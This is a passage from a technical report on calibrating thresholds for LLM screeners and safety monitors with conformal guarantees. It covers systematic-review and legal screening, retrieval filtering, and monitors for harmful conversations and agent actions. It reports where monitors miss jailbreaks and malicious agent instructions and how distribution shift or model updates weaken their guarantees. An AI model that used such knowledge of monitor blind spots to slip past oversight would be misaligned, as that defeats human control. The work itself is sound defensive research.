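*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* used far fewer examples. For each review, the researchers refined the prompt on only five studies, two eligible and three not, aiming for 100% recall. They reported recall of 90 to 100% for two models and 77 to 89% for the third, Qwen 2.5. The test sets held between 18 and 68 eligible studies. A screener that finds all 18 could still have a true miss rate of 15%, and one that finds all 68 could have a rate of 4.3%.

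Small numbers of positives are also a problem in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, which tested GPT-5.4 mini on eight reviews of drug classes. Only one review had more than 59 included studies. Telling the model when a separate classifier was unsure about a paper gave the highest average recall, 92%.

A threshold on the model's confidence would have been hard to set here, because the only levels were low, medium and high. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this probably understates how well confidence could rank the records, because the researchers didn't reverse the confidence number for exclusions. Their software also excluded any record for which it couldn't read the model's answer.

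The researchers also asked the model to reconsider when its first answer sounded unsure, which happened for 22% of records. They gave it the classifier's assessment, but it never changed its decision. Asking the same model again is therefore no substitute for lowering the threshold, at least with this model and prompt.

### Legal review

The Redgrave test, which Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, is the most detailed recent evidence on a language model in legal review. Relativity's generative AI tool selected about 22% of all documents and found 64 of the 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample. Redgrave's lawyers wrote the prompts for this case, so nothing was carried over from another case.

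The sample can also be used to test a recall target. With nine misses among 73 positives, it falls just short of certifying 80% recall with 95% confidence, while nine among 76 would have been enough. A few more random documents might have let the law firm certify that target. The firm would also have had to choose between the tool's two cut-offs beforehand, or correct for testing both.

Redgrave reported 88% recall for the AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning process. Cormack and Grossman object that the comparison was unequal. In the older process, junior lawyers read the documents the software selected and removed any they considered non-responsive, whereas the AI tool's selections counted without that check.

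| Method | Recall, software's selection | Recall, after junior lawyers' check |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tool | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older machine-learning tool | 97% | 64% |

The older tool reached 97% by selecting about three-quarters of the collection, so the first column doesn't show that it is the better screener. The drop from the first column to the second matters more for anyone relying on a guarantee, because no threshold on the screener can recover the responsive documents that the junior lawyers rejected. If a screener with a certified recall of 95% passes documents to reviewers who recognise 66% of the responsive ones, as these lawyers did, the final recall will be around 63%.

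Cormack and Grossman also trained a conventional classifier on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It roughly matched the AI tool at both of the tool's cut-offs and provided an estimate of its recall, but not a bound, at any other cut-off. So a language model isn't always necessary, particularly when a team has to label a couple of thousand documents for calibration anyway. This was a single case about opioids, a heavily publicised subject that the language model may have known well.

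### Filtering retrieved passages

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for passages related to a user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Some systems add a filter that drops passages unlikely to help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that this is the same screening problem, because the model can't use a passage it never receives.

Conformal filtering sets the cut-off from questions for which people have marked the passages containing the evidence. The example to calibrate on is a whole question, not a passage, because passages retrieved for the same question aren't independent of each other. With 200 questions and a 5% target, the method has three steps:

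1. For each question, find the lowest score among its marked passages.
2. Sort these 200 scores. Since 0.05 × 201 = 10.05, the threshold is the tenth-lowest.
3. For a new question, drop every passage that scores below the threshold.

If the new question is exchangeable with the 200 questions, the filter has at most a 5% chance of dropping one or more of the passages the question needs. Keeping every such passage is a strict requirement when several contain the same fact. A user who needs to keep only one of them can use each question's highest marked score in step 1, which gives a higher threshold and a shorter prompt.

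The bound is easier to obtain here than in a systematic review because a team can write and label a few hundred questions but can't create more eligible studies. However, it covers only passages that the search returned, not evidence that the search missed. It also doesn't cover the final answer, which can contradict the right passage or fail to use it even when the model receives it.

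## Results on safety monitors

A document screener receives a complete text and decides once, but a safety monitor often has to judge a reply or conversation that is still in progress. Such a monitor computes a new score at each step (a token, sentence or turn) and can raise an alarm at any step. It misses a harmful conversation only if every step scores below the threshold.

### One threshold for a whole conversation

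Suppose a monitor gives the four turns of a harmful conversation scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. Any threshold up to 0.8 catches this conversation, and any higher threshold misses it. Only the highest score matters, so the threshold rules for single texts also work for conversations:

1. Run the monitor over every step of each harmful calibration conversation, without stopping at alarms, and record the highest score.
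2. Sort these highest scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold.
3. In use, raise an alarm the first time a score reaches the threshold.

k is the same as for single texts. With 100 harmful conversations and a 5% target, k is 5 for an average guarantee and 2 for a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%. The scores within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, because the exchangeable examples are whole conversations. But the calibration conversations have to be typical in length as well as content, since a longer conversation gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm.

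Some monitors raise an alarm only after several consecutive flags, a variant that *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) also examines. If a monitor needs three flags in a row, the number to record in step 1 is the largest value that three consecutive scores all reach.

The guarantee also assumes that the monitor ends the conversation at the first alarm. If it blocks one message and lets the conversation continue, the rest of the conversation may be unlike anything in the calibration set. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reran 389 attacks on an AI agent with and without a monitor that blocked individual actions. The monitor stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Random differences between runs may explain some of these.

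### Why a limit on single steps isn't enough

A team could instead treat each message as one example and limit the share of harmful messages that the monitor misses. This doesn't guarantee the same limit on the share of harmful conversations missed. Suppose 50 conversations contain 19 harmful messages each and another 50 contain one each, 1,000 in total. A monitor that misses only the messages in the second group misses 5% of the harmful messages but 50% of the harmful conversations.

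Sometimes a single dangerous answer does the damage, so the monitor has to catch every harmful step. If it misses each one independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H harmful steps gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

With β = 5% and ten harmful steps, this is 40%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes the same problem for chatbot guarantees, where a per-turn safety bound shrinks exponentially when multiplied over many turns.

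Ray gives two ways to keep the overall chance of a miss at 5%. A team can divide the limit by the number of steps, which gives 0.5% per step and holds even if the misses aren't independent. But an average guarantee at 0.5% takes at least 199 harmful calibration steps. The team can instead calibrate on whole episodes and count an episode as a miss if any harmful step gets through, which takes only 19 harmful episodes. It then records the lowest score among each episode's harmful steps, as with the marked passages in retrieval.

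False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, it could interrupt up to 20% of harmless 20-turn conversations, or 18% if the errors are independent. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that their conformal test for new kinds of attack is valid for a single prompt but has no guarantee over a whole stream of prompts.

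### Tests of a one-threshold monitor

Schirmer and colleagues tested the one-threshold design in July 2026, using a second model's estimate of the probability that the text so far is safe. Their paper codes safe texts as 1 and unsafe texts as 0. In this report, the unsafe texts are the positives, so the score is one minus that probability.

They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Positives | Source of the score |
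|---|---|---|
| MATH | worked solutions with a wrong final answer | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model that rates each step of a solution |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | conversations in which a human tester got the model to misbehave | Llama Guard, which rates the conversation after each turn |
| FineHarm | harmful replies to a single prompt | SCM, a small model trained to detect harm token by token |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B wrote the solutions for MATH and got 90% and 26% of the problems right, respectively. SCM and FineHarm come from *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which labelled the tokens in 29,000 prompt–response pairs.

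#### Results with a limit on false alarms

The main experiments limit false alarms, so they calibrate on safe texts and give no guarantee about misses. Schirmer and colleagues compared their thresholds with the e-valuator, a sequential test that trains a separate classifier for each step. The classifiers estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in an unsafe text than in a safe one. This ratio behaves like the gambler's wealth in the betting bound, so if the estimates were exact, a monitor with a 5% limit could raise an alarm at a ratio of 20. A second version of the test sets the alarm level from the highest ratios reached in held-out safe texts.

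Over ten runs, thresholds calibrated with either the average or the high-probability method met their false-alarm guarantees on all three datasets. The first version of the e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions, probably because its estimated ratios weren't accurate enough.

On MATH, the high-probability threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the second version of the e-valuator, and the average-guarantee threshold caught more than the high-probability one. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. This average includes only the wrong solutions that a monitor catches, so a method can look faster because it misses those that take longer to detect.

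On the harm datasets, the quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With SCM's scores, the simple thresholds caught nearly all the harmful replies in FineHarm. With Llama Guard's scores, monitors caught less than 80% of the successful attacks in the Red Teaming data, so a monitor can meet its false-alarm limit and still miss many attacks. The FineHarm result is probably optimistic for a new product, because SCM was trained on examples from the same dataset. Newer guard models may do better on the Red Teaming conversations than Llama Guard, which dates from 2023.

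Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the lowest token log-probability in each step of Mistral's solutions as the score, which requires no second model. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the separate model caught more than 90%.

#### Results with a limit on misses

An appendix reports the reverse calibration, which limits misses instead of false alarms and sets the threshold using only the wrong solutions in MATH. Both the average and the high-probability methods controlled the miss rate, but at strict targets they produced many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral.

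Schirmer and colleagues link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. Any effect of that share on the false-alarm rate would have to be indirect, because the rate is calculated only from correct solutions. Claude gets few problems wrong, so a calibration set of a given size contains fewer positives and the threshold has to be more conservative. Claude's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

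The appendix includes neither harm dataset, so it supports the method but doesn't show how many harmless conversations a monitor would interrupt to meet a limit on missed harm. Schirmer and colleagues knew of no other monitoring tool with a guarantee on misses. Jawad and colleagues have since certified the missed-attack rate of prompts that judge complete texts.

### When the alarm comes

Under a bound on misses, an alarm on the last word of a reply counts as a success, even though the user may already have read the rest. De Negri and colleagues measured how late alarms came for a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of normal replies in the validation data raised an alarm.

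On one model, four monitors all detected nearly every failing reply. One of them flagged the last token of any reply that reached the length limit, so it could never warn in time. The other three used the model's internal activations. On two of the three models tested, monitors of this type typically raised their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, but on the third they typically raised it afterward.

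Monitors can often recognise harmful replies early. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that SCM performed about as well as detectors that read the full reply, while reading only 18% of the tokens on average. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. The researchers chose the guard's threshold for early stopping, not for a low false-alarm rate, so the 95.0% isn't comparable with results under a strict false-alarm limit.

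A team can include a deadline in the bound. To require an alarm within the first 50 tokens, for example, it records the highest score in those tokens for each harmful calibration reply and sets the threshold from these scores. An alarm after that point then counts as a miss. The threshold will usually be lower than without the deadline, so the monitor will also interrupt more harmless replies.

### Guarantees about other events

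Several recent guardrails have finite-sample guarantees, but the event they bound isn't always a missed harmful text. *ConformalGuard*, for example, limits false alarms.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the average risk score that a guard model itself gives to finished replies. As the main model writes, the guard checks each claim, and the system deletes and rewrites claims that look risky. The researchers used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and a correction for testing several settings. They evaluated the method on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, and added text designed to bypass the model's safety training. With a limit of 0.10, the average risk score stayed below the limit in every setting they tested.

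This guarantee offers little assurance about harm that the guard fails to recognise. If the guard gives each of 1,000 replies a score of 0.05, the measured risk is 5%, even if 200 of the replies are harmful. Rewriting could make the problem worse, because the system revises a reply until the guard approves it, and the guard will misjudge some of the replies it approves. Kang, Chen and Li acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard. They also report no results on ordinary requests, so the effect on harmless traffic is unknown. Bounding the share of harmful replies that get through would require calibration replies with trustworthy labels.

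*CORA* (2026) limits harmful actions by AI agents that operate mobile phones. It calibrates on labelled actions and bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out automatically. This bound has the same weakness as a limit on the error among exclusions. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, an agent with no monitor meets a 1% target. Limiting misses to 5% of harmful actions would require a target of 0.025% (0.5% × 5%), which takes at least 3,999 labelled actions to certify.

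*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for different kinds of data in an agent's tool calls. With 30 calibration examples of one kind, the method can't certify a limit below 1/31, or about 3.2%. If the limit set for that kind is lower, the method either blocks the data or pools it with other high-risk kinds. Pooling can make a certificate possible, but only for the group as a whole.

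### Risk estimates without a bound

A monitor can also estimate risk accurately without guaranteeing a miss rate. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the first few steps of a reply whether it will turn out unsafe. This model's input is the probabilities that the main model assigns to possible next tokens. For each training target, they stopped a reply early, sampled 16 continuations, had a judge model label each one, and used the fraction labeled unsafe.

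ProbGuard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than the best competing method's. But the comparison favours ProbGuard, because the researchers trained it to predict their own judge's labels and tested it against the same kind of target. Most of the competing guards had been trained to classify texts rather than to predict how a reply might continue.

They also tested ProbGuard against six types of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Each type was tried on 100 harmful requests from each of two datasets. Without a defence, 54% of the attacks succeeded on one dataset and 38% on the other. With ProbGuard checking the first ten steps, less than 1% succeeded on either dataset, and no type of jailbreak succeeded on more than one request in 100. However, one success in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence.

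The researchers chose the threshold that maximised F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. This doesn't fix the miss rate in advance. They also don't report ProbGuard's false-alarm rate on harmless requests, so it is unclear how many of these the monitor would stop.

Calibrated risks are still useful for estimating how many harmful replies pass the monitor. If 1,000 replies pass with an average estimated risk of 1%, about ten of them are likely to be harmful. But the share of harmful replies missed also depends on how many the monitor stopped. Those ten would be 5% of all harmful replies if it had stopped 190 others, and half if it had stopped only ten. The estimate also depends on the probabilities being accurate for new traffic. A team that needs a bound on the miss rate could use ProbGuard's output as a score and set the threshold from labelled harmful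 replies.

### Limiting misses and false alarms together

A limit on misses sets a maximum for the threshold, while a limit on false alarms sets a minimum. A single threshold can meet both limits only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Suppose a monitor flags a conversation when its highest score reaches a threshold, and a team has 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations for calibration. The team wants to miss at most 5% of harmful conversations and flag at most 1% of harmless ones, each with 95% confidence. The limit on misses requires a threshold no higher than the second-lowest of these scores among the harmful conversations, say 0.35. The limit on false alarms allows at most four of the 1,000 harmless conversations to reach the threshold, so it must be above the fifth-highest score among the harmless conversations, say 0.62. No threshold satisfies both conditions. If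 the two values were reversed, any threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.62 would satisfy both, and the two limits would hold together with at least 90% confidence.

More calibration data narrows the safety margins but doesn't improve how well the score separates the classes. The next table shows the AUROC needed to meet both limits with unlimited data, if the highest scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow normal distributions with equal variance.

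| Limit on misses | Limit on false alarms | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.990 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.9975 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.9995 |

Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, so AUROC can't replace a direct check. Ray recommends stating the target as a pair, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false alarms, and testing whether the score can meet it.

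In Ray's own test, the 23 monitors had to distinguish 35 malicious instructions from 97 legitimate ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.86, far below any in the table. At a 5% limit on misses, the calibrated threshold made every monitor block everything. It would have done so however good the monitor was, because only half of the malicious instructions were used for calibration, and those 17 or 18 positives are fewer than the 19 that a 5% limit requires. At the more informative 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones.

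A monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate can still miss more than half of harmful prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used reworded and disguised requests to test monitors that read a model's internal activations. They set each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Monitors reading the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals.

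A guard model's default threshold does not reliably show how the model balances false alarms against missed unsafe content. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. On the medical queries described in the first section, however, ShieldGemma raised few false alarms. Teams therefore need to measure both error rates on their own traffic.

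If no threshold meets both limits, a team can relax one of them, improve the score or have people review the uncertain cases. De Negri and colleagues suggest that for harmful content it may make sense to fix the miss rate, since a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. The number of false alarms then depends on the volume of traffic. *ConformalGuard* gives the example of an email filter whose 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. At the 78% rate in Ray's test, the same filter would send analysts 39,000 a day.

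## When new inputs differ from the calibration set

Distribution shift is a risk for any screener applied to texts that arrive after calibration, such as a safety monitor or a screener that reuses last year's threshold to update a review.

The rank proof relies on a new positive being equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, which no longer holds under shift. Without shift, with 100 calibration positives and k = 5, a new positive has a 5 in 101 chance of falling below the threshold. If new positives tend to score lower than the calibration positives, they fall below it more often, and the calibration data can't limit how much more often. If they tend to score higher, the rule is only more cautious than it needs to be.

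### Which changes matter

| What changes | Example | Bound on the false-exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Harmful messages double in number but are of the same kinds | Holds |
| The negatives | A news event prompts harmless questions about weapons | Holds, but false alarms may rise |
| The mix of positives | Harmful messages in other languages become more common | Can fail |
| The definition of a positive | A review team widens its inclusion criteria | Can fail |
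| The screener | A vendor updates the model | Can fail |

A change in prevalence alone does not affect the guarantee on the false-exclusion rate, because the calibration uses only positives. Suppose a screener excludes 5% of positives and 80% of negatives, and prevalence rises from 2% to 20%. Among 10,000 texts, the number of positives rises from 200 to 2,000, and the number of positives excluded rises from 10 to 100. The false-exclusion rate is still 5%. However, the share of excluded texts that are positive rises from 0.13% to 1.5% (100 of 6,500), so a limit on that share would need a new calibration.

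In practice, when the prevalence of harmful messages changes, the kind of harmful messages usually changes too. If their number suddenly doubles, the extra ones probably have a common cause and resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones.

A change in the mix of positives does affect the bound. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of harmful messages of a common type and 30% of a rarer, harder type:

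| Common type | Harder type | False-exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16% |

The monitor met its 5% target when the team calibrated it. It now misses three times as many positives as the target allows because the mix of positives has changed, although its accuracy on each type has not. It fails the target whenever the harder type makes up more than 10.7% of positives. The team sampled its positives correctly, unlike a team that calibrates on the results of an old keyword search, and the bound was valid at the time of calibration.

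A new definition of a positive is easier to handle, as long as the team notices it. The team can relabel the calibration texts under the new definition, including those it used to count as negatives, and set the threshold again.

### Two tests on other sources

Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of policy violations, using its own safe-or-unsafe verdicts. It missed 15% of the violations in a curated set and 46% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Ray attributes the difference to the classifier's categories, which were designed for harmful content and only partly fit violations by agents. AgentDojo has only 35 malicious instructions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 46% figure is wide, from roughly 29% to 63%, but even the lower end is nearly double the rate on the curated set.

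Llama Guard blocked 9% of legitimate requests in one set and 10% in the other. A team that moved the classifier from one kind of violation to the other and monitored only this rate would not have noticed a problem.

*ConformalGuard* measured how a smaller shift affected its phishing detectors' false-alarm rates. The researchers calibrated on legitimate emails from one of two public collections, Enron and SpamAssassin, and tested on the other, with a target rate of 1%. BERT calibrated on Enron had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on SpamAssassin, compared with 1.1% when it was also calibrated on SpamAssassin. GPT-4o calibrated on SpamAssassin had a rate of 1.7% on Enron, compared with 0.1% when the sources matched. When it was calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin, its rate was zero.

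Claude's rates were 0.6% on SpamAssassin and 0.8% on Enron, whether or not the calibration set came from the same collection. Claude gave few distinct scores, so both collections probably led to the same threshold. When scores are this coarse, a small shift can leave the threshold unchanged, but a slightly larger one can move it by a whole step, which may be what happened to GPT-4o.

### Allowing for a limited shift

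If the shift is small enough, the user can add a margin for it. The *total variation distance* ε between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. One such event is "a positive scores below t". At any threshold t, the share of new positives that the screener excludes is therefore at most ε higher than the share of old ones. If the calibrated rule keeps the old rate at or below α, then

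false-exclusion rate on new positives ≤ α + ε.

*ConformalGuard* gives this bound for false alarms on legitimate email, and the same argument applies to misses. The bound holds for both the average and the high-probability guarantee. A user who wants a 5% limit and is sure that ε is at most 2% can calibrate to 3%. The high-probability version then needs at least 99 positives instead of 59. If ε is 5% or more, no calibration target is strict enough to guarantee the 5% limit.

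The bound is often much higher than the actual false-exclusion rate. In the example with two types of harmful message, the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50. If the two types never overlap, ε is 40%, and the bound for a 5% target is 45%. The actual rate is 16%, because the 40% of positives that changed type became only 28 percentage points more likely to be missed.

The emails in *ConformalGuard* are a more extreme case. A simple classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. If it does about as well on the two legitimate collections alone, the distance between their texts is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate, yet the largest rate in the test was 2.1%. A user can get a smaller ε by comparing the scores of the positives instead of their texts, since different texts can have similar scores. But that requires labelled positives from the new source, and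 a user who has enough of those can recalibrate on them.

#### Positives that drift over time

A related bound doesn't require the calibration positives to come from a single distribution. Barber and colleagues (2023), whose work *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) cites, give each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. If the examples are independent and example i comes from a distribution at distance εᵢ from the new one, the error rate exceeds the target by at most

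2 × Σ wᵢεᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1).

Suppose a monitoring team has 100 positives from last month, at a distance of 1% from current ones, and 100 from a year ago, at a distance of 10%. The excess is at most 11 percentage points with equal weights, and at most 3.6 points if the old positives get a weight of 0.1. The team has to choose the weights without looking at the scores. It doesn't know the distances, so the formula is more useful as a reason to favour recent positives than for calculating a bound to report.

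### Weighting the calibration positives

If the user knows how the mix of texts has changed, they can correct for it exactly by using weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this method for *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of texts changes but the chance that any given text is a positive stays the same.

The weight of a text is its *density ratio*, w(x), meaning how common such texts are in use divided by how common they were during calibration. The screener then handles a new text x in three steps:

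1. Add up the weights of all the calibration positives, giving W.
2. Add up the weights of those that score at or below x, giving L.
3. Exclude x if (L + w(x)) / (W + w(x)) ≤ α.

If every weight is 1, this is the basic rule. The proof changes only in that the new positive takes each rank among the n + 1 texts with a probability proportional to the weight of the text at that rank, rather than being equally likely to take any rank.

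Suppose the calibration set has 180 positives of the common type and 20 of the harder type, but positives in use are now split 50/50. The common type gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and the harder type a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. At a 5% target, the screener can exclude a text of the harder type only if at most one of the 20 harder calibration positives scored as low as that text or lower. The unweighted rule would allow up to nine calibration positives of either type to score that low.

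A team can estimate these weights from unlabelled texts collected before and after the change. Under covariate shift, the density ratio for positives is the ratio for all texts multiplied by a constant, which cancels out of the rule. But if the definition of a positive has changed too, the weights will be wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same weighting to *label shift*, a change in prevalence alone. For a screener that calibrates only on positives, all the weights are then equal, which also shows that no correction is needed.

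Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes error rates vary more between calibration sets, and gives a rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². In the example it is 72, so the 200 positives carry about as much information as 72 unweighted ones. The average guarantee also doesn't automatically imply the high-probability one. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies the high-probability guarantee and assumes the user knows the density ratio.

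#### When the weights are estimates

In practice, users have to estimate the density ratios, usually by training a classifier to distinguish old texts from new ones and converting its probabilities into weights. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tried this on four safety classifiers and found that it silently stopped working for three.

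The inputs were *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. Each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only 300 calibration texts, so the classifier could separate the calibration texts from the new ones perfectly. It classified every calibration text as completely unlike the new ones, so they all received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they did not correct for the difference between the two sets. The effective sample size was then 300 out of 300, which a user might have taken as a good sign.

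For one of the three, Leong also split texts from a single source at random, so there was no shift to detect. The classifier still distinguished the two halves with 94% accuracy on its training texts, but did no better than chance on texts it hadn't seen.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights helped. On a set of real jailbreak prompts, the share of cases in which the prediction set included the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. But these gains are weak evidence for weighting in general. The calibration texts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, which isn't covariate shift, so no density ratio could justify a guarantee.

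In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic shift and estimated the weights from a few simple features, such as the length of the prompt and the response. Their task was to remove false claims from medical answers so that at most 10% of answers would still contain one. They put easier questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set. The groups in the table are their categories for how likely an answer is to contain false claims.

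| Risk group | Answers keeping a false claim, unweighted | Answers keeping a false claim, weighted | Claims kept, unweighted | Claims kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 7% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium | 18% | 6% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 12% | 11% | 39% | 38% |

The weights brought two groups below the limit and the third close to it, but the method then discarded far more claims in the first two. At a looser limit of 20%, the low-risk group's rate fell from 32% to 24%, while the high-risk group's rose slightly from 23% to 25%. Estimated weights seem worth using when a team has nothing better, but the method then provides only an estimate instead of a guarantee.

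### Separate thresholds for groups

A team that can tell the types of text apart can calibrate a separate threshold for each type, without knowing how the mix will change. If the false-exclusion rate is at most α for every type, it is at most α for any mix of them, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type. In the example, calibrating both thresholds to 5% would keep the overall rate at or below 5% whether the mix of harmful messages is 90/10 or 50/50.

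Noh and colleagues compare group thresholds with a single threshold from an earlier method, allowing up to 20% of answers to keep a false claim. With the single threshold, 27% of high-risk answers and 16% of low-risk answers kept one. With group thresholds, the rates were 20% and 21%. An influx of high-risk questions would therefore raise the overall error rate under the single threshold but barely change it under group thresholds.

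Group thresholds protect against changes in the mix of groups but not against changes within a group. A threshold for Spanish messages does not help if those messages become harder to recognise. To bound both rates in the example at once with δ = 5%, the team also needs 72 positives of each type. If only 10% of positives are of the harder type, it has to collect about 720 positives in total.

The team must also be able to assign a new text to its group without knowing whether the text is a positive. Language and length are easy to check, but the type of attack often isn't. If the team can't identify the group, it can calibrate each group separately and use the lowest threshold for every text. The screener then excludes fewer texts, but the bound holds for every group in the calibration set.

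### Types of positive that the calibration set lacks

Suppose a new kind of harmful message appears next month and makes up 20% of all harmful messages. The monitor might score these messages all 0.9 or all 0. The calibration data are the same in both cases, so any method that relies on them sets the same threshold. If the monitor excludes texts that score 0, it will miss every message of the new kind in the second case, and its false-exclusion rate will be at least 20%. Without further assumptions, any text might belong to the new kind, so a method that guaranteed a rate of at most 5% in both cases could not exclude any text.

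Weighting can't help when a kind of input never appeared in the calibration set, because the density ratio divides by how common that kind was during calibration, which is zero. Group thresholds can't help either, because the calibration set has no positives from the new group.

Some rare kinds of positive already exist during calibration but don't appear in the sample. A single threshold for all positives allows for these, because they come from the same distribution as the calibration positives. The Good–Turing method estimates their share of future positives as the fraction of calibration positives that are the only one of their kind. If eight of 200 calibration positives are the only one of their kind, about 4% of future positives will be of kinds the team hasn't seen, even if the distribution doesn't shift.

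Methods that treat each kind of text separately have to account for new kinds. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, 2025) studied methods that return a list of possible labels for each case. They prove that if the list can include only labels seen before, the chance that it contains the true label can fall below the target by as much as the probability of a new label. In one of their examples, that probability is 50% after 100 cases, so a method with a 90% target can't include the true label more than half the time. They solve this by adding a "joker" to the list when a statistical test can't rule out a new label. A screener could similarly keep any text whose kind might be new.

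According to Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) in *Predicted Class Correction*, some existing methods handle a class that has no calibration examples by including every label in the list, which corresponds to a screener that excludes nothing. Others use the threshold for all classes together. Their method instead predicts a threshold for the new class from the image classifier's internal weights. They tested how often the lists included the true label on 300 ImageNet classes without calibration examples. The method raised the lowest rate for any class by 5.8 percentage points without making the lists longer on average. On a dataset of animal and plant photographs it made no difference. The method guarantees only the overall rate on classes that have calibration examples. Its predicted threshold may be a better guess than the shared one, but it offers no bound for a new class.

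### Changes to the screener

A new model or prompt can change every score, even when the texts are the same. The old threshold then no longer guarantees the bound on the false-exclusion rate, because it was chosen by its rank among the old screener's scores.

A better model can raise the false-exclusion rate if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a screener uses the probability of "yes" as its score, with a threshold of 0.15, and an update doubles every text's log-odds. The ranking doesn't change, but a positive that used to score 0.20 now scores 0.06 and falls below the threshold.

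*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how much harm smaller changes can do. The study kept the model and the questions the same and varied only the temperature and the *quantization*, which is the precision used to store the model's numbers. Companies often lower the precision to save memory. The study tested eight small open-weight models under 12 combinations of settings. Each method returned a list of possible answers that should omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. The table shows how often each method omitted the correct answer with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the models.

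| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 9.8% | 36.1% | 49.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 8.8% | 17.3% | 21.1% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 9.9% | 13.7% | 17.3% |

On a fourth dataset, the average effect was within a few points of the target. The size and even the direction of the error depended on the model and the dataset, so a user can't work out a safe correction in advance. These models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently to reduced precision. But changing the temperature rescales the probabilities of a model of any size.

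Even after calibration on a mixture of all 12 settings, the lists omitted the correct answer 31.4% of the time on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating for each setting separately and using the most cautious threshold met the target in nearly every case, though the lists were longer. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this works for any setting included in the calibration. A screener that may run under several known settings could likewise use the lowest of its thresholds, but no one can calibrate for an update that the vendor hasn't released yet.

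The usual remedy is to recalibrate after every change. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the new scorer, then collecting and scoring fresh calibration examples before putting the system into use. If the old calibration positives still represent current texts, the team can rescore them with the new screener and keep the existing labels, which don't depend on the model. Rescoring 200 short texts costs very little, whereas labeling new ones is expensive.

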